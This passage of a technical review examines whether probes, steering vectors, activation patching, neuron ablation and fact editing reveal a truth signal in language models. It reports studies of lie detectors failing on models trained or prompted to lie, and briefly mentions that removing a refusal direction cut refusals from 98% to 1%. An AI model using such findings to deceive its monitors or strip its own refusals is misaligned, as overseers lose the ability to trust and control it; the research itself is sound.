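CCS has a similar problem even without labels. Its loss is zero for any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. "What a flat-earther would say" is as consistent as "true", since a flat-earther also rejects the negation of whatever he accepts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

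Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes that seem to detect truth are instead detecting how likely the text is. They built 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. These probes did poorly at separating true statements from false ones, particularly where truth and likelihood were unrelated. The activations therefore hold some information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

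*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested another rival explanation, that the probes detect wording rather than truth. It trained classifiers on only the words and short phrases in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any activations. On most of the datasets, these classifiers were close to chance. In the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, the word classifier was 49% accurate, while the published probes for 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were 97% accurate. In the transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", the word classifier scored 0%, presumably because it had learned to label a statement true when the bigger number came first, which gets every "smaller than" case backwards. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, and the one on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. Wording does not explain the transfer to Spanish translations, which is the most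 impressive transfer result, but it may well explain the result for "larger than" and "smaller than".

Newer tests are less favourable to published probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Gemma 4 31B, 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers and ran eight earlier probes on them. A probe might do well just by detecting the persona in the prompt, so they also placed the model's truthful answer after the persona prompt, as though the model had given it in character. Many of the probes failed, especially under this stricter test.

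To test eight truth probes, von Klinski and colleagues built cases that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a true answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a false answer in the right format, "[11]". In another, worked examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. In a third, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Every probe failed at least one of these tests.

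This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's result on likelihood, because activations can contain information about truth even when a particular probe relies on something easier to read. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which an answer conflicts with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Bürger co-wrote the paper, and the result fits his earlier view that better training data fixes many failures. But the same group designed both the probe and the tests, and there may be other confusions they didn't test for.

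Role-play also differs from error. The study kept only questions that the model answers correctly as its usual assistant self, so a successful probe recovers something the model would readily say if asked. When a model steadily answers "Sydney", it gives no correct answer to check the probe against. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) came closer to testing for a hidden belief. It tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, after verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The performance of two kinds of activation probe dropped sharply, although it had improved with model capability on ordinary prompted lies. A detector based on output probabilities also dropped sharply. A judge that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been selected for beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that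 current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia, while a probe on its activations gives "Canberra" the higher probability. Liu and colleagues point out that whether this resembles lying depends on the probe's confidence, and they distinguish three situations. In what they call confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. A probe that gives "Canberra" 0.55 is scored as correct, but this shows only that the activations gave little support to the model's confidence. In "deception", a label they use without claiming any intent, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some groups of questions and the output on others.

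The probe and the output rarely contradicted each other confidently on BoolQ and SciQ, and did so often only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The outputs also had information that the probes missed. On SciQ, averaging the two with suitable weights raised GPT-J's accuracy from the probe's 88.6% to 90.5%. That gain would be odd if the probe read the model's real belief and the output merely concealed it.

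These proportions come from two old models and one prompt format per dataset, and they could be quite different in a current model trained to please its users. The distinction still applies to any claim that a model "knew" the answer. Supporting such a claim requires a probe that is both correct and confident, on a type of question for which someone has checked that the probe's confidence is justified.

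A probe may find information about truth in the activations that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the final state of the residual stream has a coordinate that is 1 when the model's leading answer is false and −1 when it is true, and the unembedding matrix adds that coordinate equally to the logits for "Sydney" and "Canberra". A probe could read the coordinate without error, but the coordinate would never affect the choice between the two cities. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the model may encode truth in a form the probe can't read. To learn whether the model uses a signal, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

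## Does steering show that a truth signal drives the answer?

If adding a vector to a model's activations changes its answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the vector has some causal effect on the answer. That result alone does not show that the model represents truth with this vector, or that it answers falsely when the signal along the vector is too weak.

Steering shows that a truth signal drives the answer only if four further claims hold. The direction of the vector must matter, because any large change to the activations might stop a model from making a habitual mistake. Very different vectors must not work equally well. The answers must become truer, not just vaguer or differently worded. Finally, the model must rely on the same signal without steering.

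### Does the direction matter?

Li and colleagues compared several directions for ITI on LLaMA-7B, searching for the best strength $\alpha$ separately for each. The last column below shows how much each intervention changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction added | Strength $\alpha$ | True × informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 0 |
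| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| The probe's own direction | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Steering along the random direction gained 0.7 points and steering along the mean difference gained 11.8, so the choice of direction does seem to matter. But the comparison isn't quite even. The strength $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations along the chosen direction, and activations vary more along some directions than others, so two vectors with the same $\alpha$ can differ in length. By the KL measure, the mean difference disturbed the model over ten times as much as the random direction did. However, the search could have selected a higher strength for the other directions, so more strength presumably didn't help them.

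All of these vectors came from TruthfulQA answers, and the test questions came from the same benchmark. Marks and Tegmark set a harder test by applying directions taken from one kind of statement to another kind. They gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples followed by a claim such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", and had the models continue with TRUE or FALSE. They had already found through activation patching that the activations at a statement's last word and full stop influence this label. They added the direction at those positions for false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

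Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. The effect on false statements is then

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

Suppose $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.3. The effect is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$, where 1 would mean that the model labels false statements as true with its usual confidence. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found:

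| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, plain and negated | logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, plain and negated | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 |
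| Likely and unlikely text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A vector computed from sentences about cities almost reverses the model's true/false answers about Spanish vocabulary. The change to the activations was modest, only as large as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A general disturbance would not easily explain why adding the vector turns FALSE into TRUE and subtracting it turns TRUE into FALSE.

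The same table is weaker evidence that the mean difference steers better than a logistic probe. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. If the probe's direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, this rule gives the vector a length of $\|\Delta\mu\|\cos\varphi$. At 80 degrees, the logistic vector is 17% as long as the mean difference, which could partly explain its weaker effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, and the logistic probe had a slightly larger effect when steering from true to false (1.00 against 0.95, for directions derived from plain and negated statements about cities).

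### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

The probe's own direction had little effect in ITI, even though adding it raises the probe's score more than adding any other vector of the same length. The probe may have found a signal that the model doesn't use. A more modest explanation is that reading a feature and changing it require different directions.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this with a family of directions that runs from one use to the other:

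$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among true statements and among false ones. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, the direction whose scores best separate the two classes relative to the spread within each. As $\lambda$ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches that of the mean difference.

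The earlier example, in which a statement's activation was $(t+f,\,f)$ for truth $t$ and the city's fame $f$, shows what changes along the way. If fame has a variance of 1, the family contains these directions:

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Score it gives a statement | What adding it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,-1)$ | $t$ | truth +2, fame −1 |
| 1 | $(2,-1)$ | $2t+f$ | truth +3, fame −1 |
| 8 | $(9,-1)$ | $9t+8f$ | truth +10, fame −1 |
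| very large | $(1,0)$ | $t+f$ | truth +1, fame unchanged |

The direction $(1,-1)$ is a perfect detector, but adding it to an activation also makes the city look less famous, because the $-1$ that cancels fame in the score is added too. The mean difference is a worse detector because fame affects its score, but adding it changes only truth.

The general case works the same way. If a share $\pi$ of the statements are true, the covariance of all the activations together is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying it by the Fisher direction gives

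$$\Sigma_h\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu,$$

which is a multiple of the mean difference. So when the probe's score rises from one statement to the next, the activations on average move along $\Delta\mu$, even if the probe itself points elsewhere.

Sadeghi and Becker measured both uses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops for sentiment. To keep the comparison fair, they compared all directions at the same level of side effect, which they measured as the average KL divergence between a model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without the push. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one.

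At the main layer, the best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 and a $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance. The best steering directions had a $\lambda$ at least ten times larger. The mean difference was a mediocre detector, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the answer margin only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered better than either. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

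They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of best steering directions lay at or beyond the range of best probes, on the side of the mean difference. That count includes cases where the ranges only met, so it is slightly weaker evidence than 59 clear separations, and neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests. The directions also came from a formula, so an ordinary trained probe might behave somewhat differently. Still, the pattern is consistent, and it means that when a probe steers badly in ITI's results, the model may still use the signal the probe detected.

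### Would a different vector have worked as well?

Suppose a researcher has a vector that makes a model more truthful. Before calling it the model's representation of truth, she has to rule out that many other vectors would do the same.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can rule this out from the outputs. When someone adds $\alpha v$ to the state $h$ at some layer, the logits change by approximately $\alpha J v$ if the push is small. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

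$$J(v+v_0) = Jv,$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect to first order. The vectors with $Jv_0=0$ form the null space of $J$. If the null space contains anything other than zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model equally.

For example, suppose the state has three coordinates, and the logits for "Sydney" and "Canberra" depend only on the first two. Adding $(0,2,0)$ then has the same effect on the answer as adding $(0,2,5)$, although the two vectors are 68 degrees apart.

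The algebra is right, but a large model need not have such an idle coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, $J$ has about 128,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. The columns can therefore all be independent, in which case the null space contains only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on the "effective" rank, which ignores directions with small effects. But a small effect can become large if the added vector is long. The null space also changes with the input, whereas a fixed steering vector has to be equivalent on every prompt.

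They also did not measure $J$. They looked at how activations vary across 200 prompts and found that Llama's middle layer varied noticeably in only 59 directions. This shows where activations usually lie, but not what the later layers respond to. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so in any model of this width, at least 95% of the space would have shown no variation.

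Their main experiment added random vectors perpendicular to $v$ and scored the steered text with automatic classifiers for five traits, including truthfulness. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between steering with $v$ and with $v+v_\perp$ was below 0.2 standard deviations everywhere, which they treat as negligible. There are several reasons to doubt that this shows equivalence:

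- The added vectors had length 1, but $v$ was not scaled to any fixed length. If $v$ had length 5, the sum would point within 12 degrees of $v$, and similar results would be no surprise.
- The scores compare two steered versions with each other. They would be just as close if neither vector had changed the text much. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors at 123 degrees to each other gave similar scores, which is easier to understand if both had little effect than if both raised the score strongly.
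- The truthfulness classifier was a general-purpose language model that sorted text by label. It could judge whether an answer sounded truthful, but it had no reference answers to check facts against.
- In a further test on familiar prompts, the difference for truthfulness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath put this down to noisier classifier scores, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make a given difference look smaller.

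When they did match the lengths and compared logits directly, the perpendicular vectors had a large effect. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. They stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further, by 166. However, replacing $v$ both removes the effect of $v$ and adds a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, the expected distance is $\sqrt{113^2+118^2}\approx 163$, so this comparison would have favoured their conclusion with almost any vectors.

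The conclusion still holds without relying on a null space, provided the only evidence is a benchmark. On question $i$, a small push $\alpha v$ changes the margin between the true answer and the best false one by about $\alpha\, g_i\cdot v$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that margin. TruthfulQA's 817 questions give 817 equations for the 4,096 numbers in $v$, so $v$ could be altered in at least 3,279 dimensions without changing any of the margins. A single overall score barely constrains $v$ at all. Recording the probabilities of all 5,918 answers could in principle be enough to determine $v$, and full logits would add more equations.

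Other interventions also work, including Wang and Veitch's optimised edits at random attention heads. Marks and Tegmark tested another, shown in the last row of the table for LLaMA-2-13B. They took the mean difference between likely and unlikely passages that stated no facts. Adding it to false statements had an effect of 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction, although it classified truth poorly as a probe. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on these Spanish statements, so a push toward "likely" could produce most of the same labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest this explanation but list the result among the questions they could not answer.

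### Did the answers become truer?

Steering can raise a truth score by making a model more cautious. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of ITI, the model replied "I have no comment" to more of the questions, and the combined score for truth and informativeness rose and then fell. Dividing the combined score by the truth score gives the share of answers that were informative.

| Model | True, before and after (%) | Informative, before and after (%) | Multiple choice, before and after (%) |
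|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups trained to follow instructions. In the original LLaMA-7B, steering made about 8 more answers in 100 uninformative, which could account for nearly half of the 17.5-point gain in true answers. In Alpaca, such answers explain almost none of the gain. When Li and colleagues steered individual coordinates chosen from all heads, instead of whole heads, 55% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true, compared with 45% for their standard method in the same comparison. But only about 71% of the answers were informative, so the combined score for truth and informativeness was lower than the standard method's.

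The multiple-choice results are harder to explain by a stronger preference for truth. Such a preference should raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. Yet Alpaca's truth score doubled while its multiple-choice accuracy rose by 4 points, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy hardly moved. Multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure, because a question counts as correct only if the true answer outranks every false one. But the gap would also appear if steering mainly changed how the model begins an answer. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit misconceptions, so many of the true answers are denials. A vector that favours openings such as "Nothing happens" or "There is no evidence" would help with questions about cracking knuckles or swallowing seeds, but not with questions that need a specific fact, such as the capital of Australia.

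Li and colleagues also tested the vectors on other benchmarks, where the model had to rank a true answer above false ones and could gain nothing by refusing. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. This suggests that steering does more than make the model cautious or prone to denial. But the gains are small, and on Natural Questions, where the model chose between one true and one false answer, the steered model was still barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

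Steering a model toward caution can also differ from steering it toward truth. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown", the models abstained more but rarely corrected an error.

### Does the model use the signal when nobody is steering?

ITI shifts the activations of each selected head by 15 or 20 standard deviations. Normal text almost never produces activations that far from the mean, so the result shows how the later layers respond to extreme input. It may not show how they use the smaller differences that occur naturally along the same direction.

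Activation patching avoids this problem by copying in activations the model computed itself. Campbell and colleagues used it on LLaMA-2-70b-chat with their honest and lying prompts. They copied the attention heads' outputs at the last 25 tokens from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time on 50 examples and found that only 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, made any difference. Copying just these 46 raised accuracy on statements about science to 83%.

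The exchange also worked in reverse, with activations from the lying run cutting the honest model's accuracy on the same statements from 96% to 20%. Results varied across other topics and prompts. With the original pair of prompts, the patched lying model scored 69% on cities but 40% on inventions, below the 50% expected from guessing. With another pair, it scored at least 89% on all six topics.

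Probes trained on the same heads under the honest prompt often worked under the lying prompt up to about layer 23. In later layers, many were wrong nearly every time, with accuracies as low as 10%. Campbell and colleagues think the model may first work out whether the statement is true and then negate the result around layers 19 to 23.

This is good evidence that something in a small set of activations determines whether the model answers honestly or falsely. But the two runs contained the same statement and different instructions, so the copied activations could represent either the statement's truth value or the instruction to answer honestly. Copying activations from an honest run on a different statement would distinguish these explanations. The lying model's answer should match the truth of the other statement if the activations represent truth value, and the truth of its own statement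 if they represent the instruction. Either way, the experiment concerns facts that the model gets right when asked normally, and a model that answers "Sydney" without being told to lie may be wrong for another reason.

The opposite approach is to remove a signal and see whether the model gives fewer correct answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with individual neurons in *Truth Neurons*, counting each single coordinate of what the attention and MLP layers compute as a neuron. They gave six open models the two-choice version of TruthfulQA and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each option. This method moves a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effects on the output. They then set to zero the neurons that consistently favoured the true option.

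| Model | Neurons set to zero | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

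Setting the same number of random neurons to zero changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than a point, so the selected neurons do matter for the task, but it is less clear that they encode truth. Four of the six models fell to about 50%, the score for guessing between two options. A model would score the same if it could no longer compare the options or name its choice by letter. Only Llama-3.1-8B ended clearly below 50%, which suggests that it favored false answers. OLMo-2-7B already scored close to 50% on TruthfulQA, but on MMLU, which has four options, it dropped nearly to the 25% expected from guessing.

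The way the neurons were chosen also favoured a positive result. Li, Cao and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold for including neurons until performance changed noticeably and the model still followed instructions. They did not tune the random neurons this way. A fairer control would use the same procedure to find neurons for another two-choice task, such as picking the longer answer, and check whether removing them lowers TruthfulQA scores as much.

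### What sufficiency, necessity and specificity require

A signal is sufficient if strengthening it is enough to correct a false answer. To show this, an experimenter should start with questions the model gets wrong, find the signal's direction using other topics, keep the push within the normal range of the activations, and count only answers that are both true and informative. Marks and Tegmark came close to meeting the conditions on direction and push size, but they changed the model's true-or-false labels for simple statements instead of correcting mistakes. ITI corrected mistakes, but it used very large pushes and took its directions from the same benchmark it was tested on.

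A truth signal is necessary if correct answers depend on it. Setting activations to zero is a crude test of this, because zero may be an unusual value. Replacing the part of the activation along the truth direction with its average over many statements removes the information while keeping the model closer to its normal state. If the signal is necessary, this should reduce accuracy more than removing other directions that matter just as much to the task. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still be using the signal, because other heads or later layers can carry a copy of it.

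To be specific, the intervention has to change answers because of their truth and change little else. A specific vector would change "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia but keep "Sydney" as the city with the Opera House. It would also have to work where truth conflicts with likelihood, popularity or a habit of denial. Marks and Tegmark's negated Spanish statements are suitable for testing the conflict with likelihood, because their truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.89. On those statements, a vector for truth and a vector for likely text should push the labels in opposite directions.

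## What does training change in the weights?

Suppose a model, when asked for Australia's capital, answers "Sydney" before fine-tuning and "Canberra" afterwards. Training may have added the fact to the weights, or the weights may already have held it and training made the model more likely to state it instead of the popular mistake. If training only adds facts, the model should improve only on facts in the training data. A greater tendency to state known facts should also improve its answers to questions the training didn't cover, as long as it already knows the answers.

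### Overwriting a single fact

Much of the evidence about how weights store facts comes from editing facts one at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test, to find which parts of the model mattered most for recalling a fact. These were the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these layers store facts, and built the editing method ROME (rank-one model editing) on that idea.

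ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. The matrix receives a vector $k$, the key, which identifies the subject, and returns a value $Wk$, which carries what the layer has to add about it. To make a model name Canberra, ROME takes the key $k_*$ for "Australia" and searches for a value $v_*$ that leads the later layers to output "Canberra". It then adds to $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

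where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_* - Wk_*$, so the edited matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for Australia.

The edit also affects other subjects if their keys overlap with Australia's. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and Australia's key is $k_* = (1,0)$. A subject with the key $(0,1)$ keeps its old value, but one with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. Editing the model's answer for the capital of Australia could therefore also alter its answer for the capital of New Zealand.

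Meng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J on a new fact always installed it, but the model then answered nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrongly. ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and changed fewer neighbouring facts. The new "facts" in these tests were false, so ROME can install "Sydney" as the capital of Australia as easily as "Canberra". ROME needs only a matrix that maps keys to values, so it also works outside transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

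### The layer that carries a fact and the layer to edit

ROME's edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there, but they had compared averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, the tracing results barely helped predict which edits would succeed.

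Part of that result could be a ceiling effect. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. ROME averaged 99% at its default layer and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Because success was so uniform, there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer may come from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

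The other experiments largely answer this objection. They used four editing methods and varied the goal of the edit, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer when noise obscures the subject. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to work on a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

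Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one can override what several others contribute. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts they tested in layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J, but edits to layers 4–9 still changed the model's output.

Neither a large tracing effect at layer 6 nor a successful edit there shows that the original fact was located in that layer's weights. Similarly, if fine-tuning some weights corrects a false answer, this shows that those weights can change the answer, but the false answer may have come from other weights.

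Researchers kept using tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found larger effects in the first MLP, and edited there. This is a reasonable way to pick one layer for all facts, but it doesn't address Hase and colleagues' point about individual facts.

### How a truth signal can emerge from unlabelled text

Pretraining also produces the truth directions that probes find, although nobody labels the training text as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show how this could happen.

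Each training example has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another such pair, for instance "Australia Canberra France Paris". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices an error in the first pair can therefore predict the second one better. With many possible attributes, the saving per prediction is at most

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

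bits. This is 1 bit if half of the examples are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are, so in mostly accurate text the incentive to track truth is weak.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer. During training, its weight matrix takes on a structure that compares what the model remembers with what it reads. When it reads a subject $x$ followed by an attribute $y$, it adds two differences to the residual stream. In the simplest case, and up to a scale factor, their sum is

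$$\zeta = a\,\big(e_{s(y)} - e_x\big) + b\,\big(u_{g(x)} - u_y\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, $s(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. The vectors $e$ stand for tokens the model reads, and the vectors $u$ for tokens it may output. If $a = b = 1$, all the terms cancel after "Australia Canberra", so $\zeta = 0$. After "Australia Tokyo", $\zeta$ is the sum of the vectors for Japan and Canberra minus those for Australia and Tokyo, and its squared length is 4.

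The model then divides its whole state by the state's length, a normalisation step that is standard in modern transformers. If the rest of the state has a squared length of 5, the divisor is $\sqrt5\approx 2.2$ after the true pair and $\sqrt9=3$ after the false one. The score for "Paris" as the capital of France is then about a third higher after the true pair, so the model gives this memorised answer a higher probability. After the false pair, "Canberra" also remains as a competitor to "Paris".

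Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true from false. The divisor is smaller after a true pair, so any component that is the same in every sequence becomes larger. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model, without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute.

A version of the model that also learns its token vectors and attention was trained with 512 subjects and 99% true examples. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Until then, the model predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was wrong. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on pairs of simple English sentences, also memorised the facts before the signal appeared.

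In this account, the truth signal depends on stored facts, so a model that had never learned Australia's capital could not flag "Sydney" as wrong. "Correct" also means only the attribute that training text gives most often, so the signal would mark a misconception as true if most of the text repeated it. Such a signal would be least useful for the imitative falsehoods that TruthfulQA was built around.

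The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues counted events in news articles that annotators had marked as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so a true report that nobody was injured can contain an event marked false.

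The test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. Two false sentences before the prompt cut the probability of the correct answer to less than a quarter of what it was after two true sentences. Adding a vector that pointed from false to true activations raised the probability again, even after false sentences. The signal may track whether the surrounding text is reliable, with the model relying less on its memory when the text is not. Steering toward truth would then work partly by making the model treat its context as reliable. If the model instead tended to imitate whatever examples were in its prompt, false sentences would also make correct answers less likely, but there would be less reason to expect this particular vector to help.

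### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi and colleagues had proposed a related explanation in 2023, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Text on the internet comes from groups of writers who share features, and some groups are more accurate than others. A model that predicts such text well learns to infer the kind of writer, or "persona", behind a text and to continue it as that kind of writer would.

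"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports that a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model began to write it, and that fine-tuning on one set of facts made the model more truthful on other topics. Fine-tuning on answers about health cannot teach a model facts about law, so if its answers about law improve, training has probably changed its tendency to use what it already knows. On TruthfulQA, though, the model could also have learned a habit of denying the premise of health questions and carried it over to law.

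According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the persona account assumes that true and false statements differ in wording, such as the formal tone of an encyclopedia. Their toy model develops a truth signal without such cues. The false sentences in the Llama-3-8B test also differed from the true ones only in the attribute, so tone can't explain that effect. Real text offers both kinds of evidence, and a model could easily use both.

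On either account, a small amount of fine-tuning could have broad effects by changing the kind of text the model imitates. It could lead a model that usually imitates careless writers to answer "Canberra", but only if the model had already learned the fact.

### What post-training leaves in place

If pretraining creates a truth signal, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant may leave that signal largely unchanged. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this by comparing the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their official instruction-tuned versions and with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

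To find where language models store facts, Du and colleagues paired true and false statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the false one at each token and layer, and measured how far this moved the model's label from FALSE to TRUE. On all seven datasets, the maps of these effects correlated at 0.98 or higher between Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions. They concluded that post-training hardly changes where a model stores knowledge.

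The design makes a high correlation likely whether or not the weights changed. In any model, copying the early activation for "Paris" over the one for "Seattle" is almost the same as replacing the word. In the last layers, the effect has to appear at the final token, where the model produces its label. Du and colleagues also set the weaker half of the range of effects to zero, which hides smaller differences. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, so it can't show that the weights storing it stayed the same.

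The results for the truth direction are better evidence. Du and colleagues computed each model's truth direction as the mean difference between its activations on true and false statements, then tested it on held-out datasets. The base model's direction classified the instruction-tuned Llama's activations to within 4 percentage points of the tuned model's own direction on every dataset, and sometimes did better. It also steered the tuned model's labels about as well, with effects of 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the tuned model's own.

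A similar test on refusal shows that the method can detect a change when there is one. The instruction-tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut the rate to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction left it at 95%. Post-training had changed the refusal direction substantially and the truth direction very little.

So post-training didn't need to create a truth signal for simple statements. If the tuned model also gives more true answers, the cause is more likely to be how it uses the signal, or how it has learned to answer, than a new ability to tell true from false. This inference applies only to simple statements that both models can label. Du and colleagues did not test whether the signal is still present on questions that the models get wrong.

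### Training for factual answers

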